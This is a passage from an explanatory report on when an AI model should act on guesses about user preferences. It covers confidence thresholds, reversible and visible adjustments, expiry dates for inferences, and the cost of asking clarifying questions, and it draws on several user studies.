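| 46% | 235 words | 306 words |
| 74% | 165 words | 246 words |
| 91% | 123 words | 171 words |

After three brief messages, the assistant would shorten its answers only slightly, from 335 to 306 words, and wouldn't need to ask anything.

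Partial adjustment doesn't help if harm grows in direct proportion to the distance between the response and what the user wants. A compromise is then no better than the better of the two extremes, so the original threshold applies. Some preferences also have no useful middle, such as whether to answer in French or include a safety warning.

Concern for minority users is another reason to compromise. In Park and colleagues' model, giving each user exactly what their likely cluster wants produces the best average result. But when the worst-off users are given more weight, the best response can mix the choices of both clusters.

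### Reversible changes and visible guesses

A developer can also lower the threshold by making wrong guesses less harmful. If a "show more" button reduces the loss from an overly short answer from 4G to G, the threshold falls from 80% to 50%, and the assistant needs four cues instead of seven. But the button helps only users who know that something is missing. A label such as "More on ventilation and carbon monoxide" would reduce the loss further, because users could see what the short answer left out.

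It therefore makes sense to start with changes that users can easily notice and undo, such as bullet points or a shorter introduction. Users' reactions to these changes also provide evidence for or against larger ones. Similarly, if a user ignored LookOut's offer to schedule a meeting, LookOut apologized and disappeared. It waited longer before disappearing when it was more confident that the user wanted help.

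The assistant can also say what it has assumed, for example by adding "I've kept this short because your last few questions were brief". Dey and colleagues count relying on an unstated assumption about the user as an error. An and colleagues suggest showing the evidence for a guess instead of a figure such as "72% confident", and offering simple corrections such as "not true for me" or "only when I am alone". The second correction is especially useful because it narrows where the preference applies without discarding it.

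Users seem fairly willing to look at such guesses. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that drew conclusions from people's ChatGPT histories and linked each one to the messages behind it. They showed 18 regular users 215 conclusions about themselves. Participants reacted with curiosity and interest more than distress, although most found at least one conclusion uncomfortable, usually because it misrepresented them or they didn't want the system to know or use it. Some wanted wrong conclusions corrected or removed. The participants had agreed to share their chats, so they may be more relaxed about this than most users, and reading a list once in a study is different from seeing assumptions in every answer.

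### Expiry dates

An assistant can give each guess an expiry date, because confidence in a guess should fall as it ages. At the rate of change assumed earlier (a 5% chance each month of taking on a random user's preference), if an assistant starts out 99% confident in a preference that 20% of users hold, its confidence falls below 95% after about one month, below 80% after just over five months, and below 50% after about 19 months.

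Expiry dates should therefore depend on the harm of a wrong guess as well as on how quickly the preference changes. When a date passes, the assistant can keep the preference but go back to asking, or to a milder adjustment, and set a new date if the user confirms it.

### When costs are hard to measure

A rough estimate of the ratio of L to G is often enough to set the threshold, so the developer doesn't need to know exactly how much a user loses from an overly short answer, which nobody can measure. If L is between 2G and 8G, the threshold is between 67% and 89%, and reaching it takes six to nine cues in the running example. Small errors in the threshold also do little harm, because acting and keeping the default are almost equally good near the correct value.

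To estimate the ratio, a developer could have users compare the default response with one based on a right guess and one based on a wrong guess. Ratings alone would understate the loss when users don't notice what is missing, so someone should also check the responses for important omissions. The developer could also start with a proposed threshold and ask whether the ratio it implies seems reasonable. A 90% threshold, for example, implies that a wrong guess is nine times as bad as a right one is good. LookOut let its users make this judgment, either by rating the outcomes or by setting the two thresholds directly.

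Measuring G matters because it may be smaller than expected. *UXBench Pro* (2026) compared responses written with a user profile to responses written without one. An evaluator who didn't know the profile preferred the response written without it in 62.5% of comparisons, and an evaluator who saw the user's true profile still preferred that response in 54.8%. This may be because most assistants shortened their responses when they had a profile. Those that shortened them most did worst, and GPT-5.5, the only one that didn't systematically shorten them, was the only one to benefit with all five types of user. If a right guess doesn't improve the response, G is zero or negative, and the assistant shouldn't act on the guess however confident it is.

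### Whether questions annoy users

Users may dislike being asked, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that modelling the effort a question demands is an open problem. The burden also depends on timing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites experiments from 2004 and 2008 showing that when an interruption comes affects how well people do a task, and that they need time to recover from a badly timed one. Horvitz found that people reading longer emails took longer to welcome LookOut's help, so LookOut waited longer before offering it.

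Asking a few well-chosen questions first can make people more satisfied with recommendations. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), Zheng, Zheng and colleagues gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or an apartment. Half of them answered two multiple-choice questions about their preferences, then received recommendations that took their answers into account. They felt better understood and were more satisfied than those who received recommendations immediately.

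But they also spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including ones that broke a stated requirement. They were more likely to miss such a mistake when it concerned a part of the decision they had been asked about. The experiment can't separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the better-fitting recommendations that followed. Still, asking questions may have a drawback that satisfaction ratings don't show. An assistant that asks about delivery, for example, should check its own answer on delivery especially carefully.

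Each further question probably burdens the user more. If the burden is 0.4 for the first question, 0.6 for the second and 0.8 for the third, then with G = 1 and L = 4 the assistant should ask the first when its confidence is between 40% and 90%, the second only between 60% and 85%, and the third never. An and colleagues suggest letting users limit the number of questions, postpone them, or mark situations in which the assistant shouldn't interrupt. When questions are limited, the assistant should save them for preferences that will matter in many later conversations. It should also skip any question whose answer wouldn't change what it does because, as *Proactive Service Agents* notes, such an answer has no value as information.
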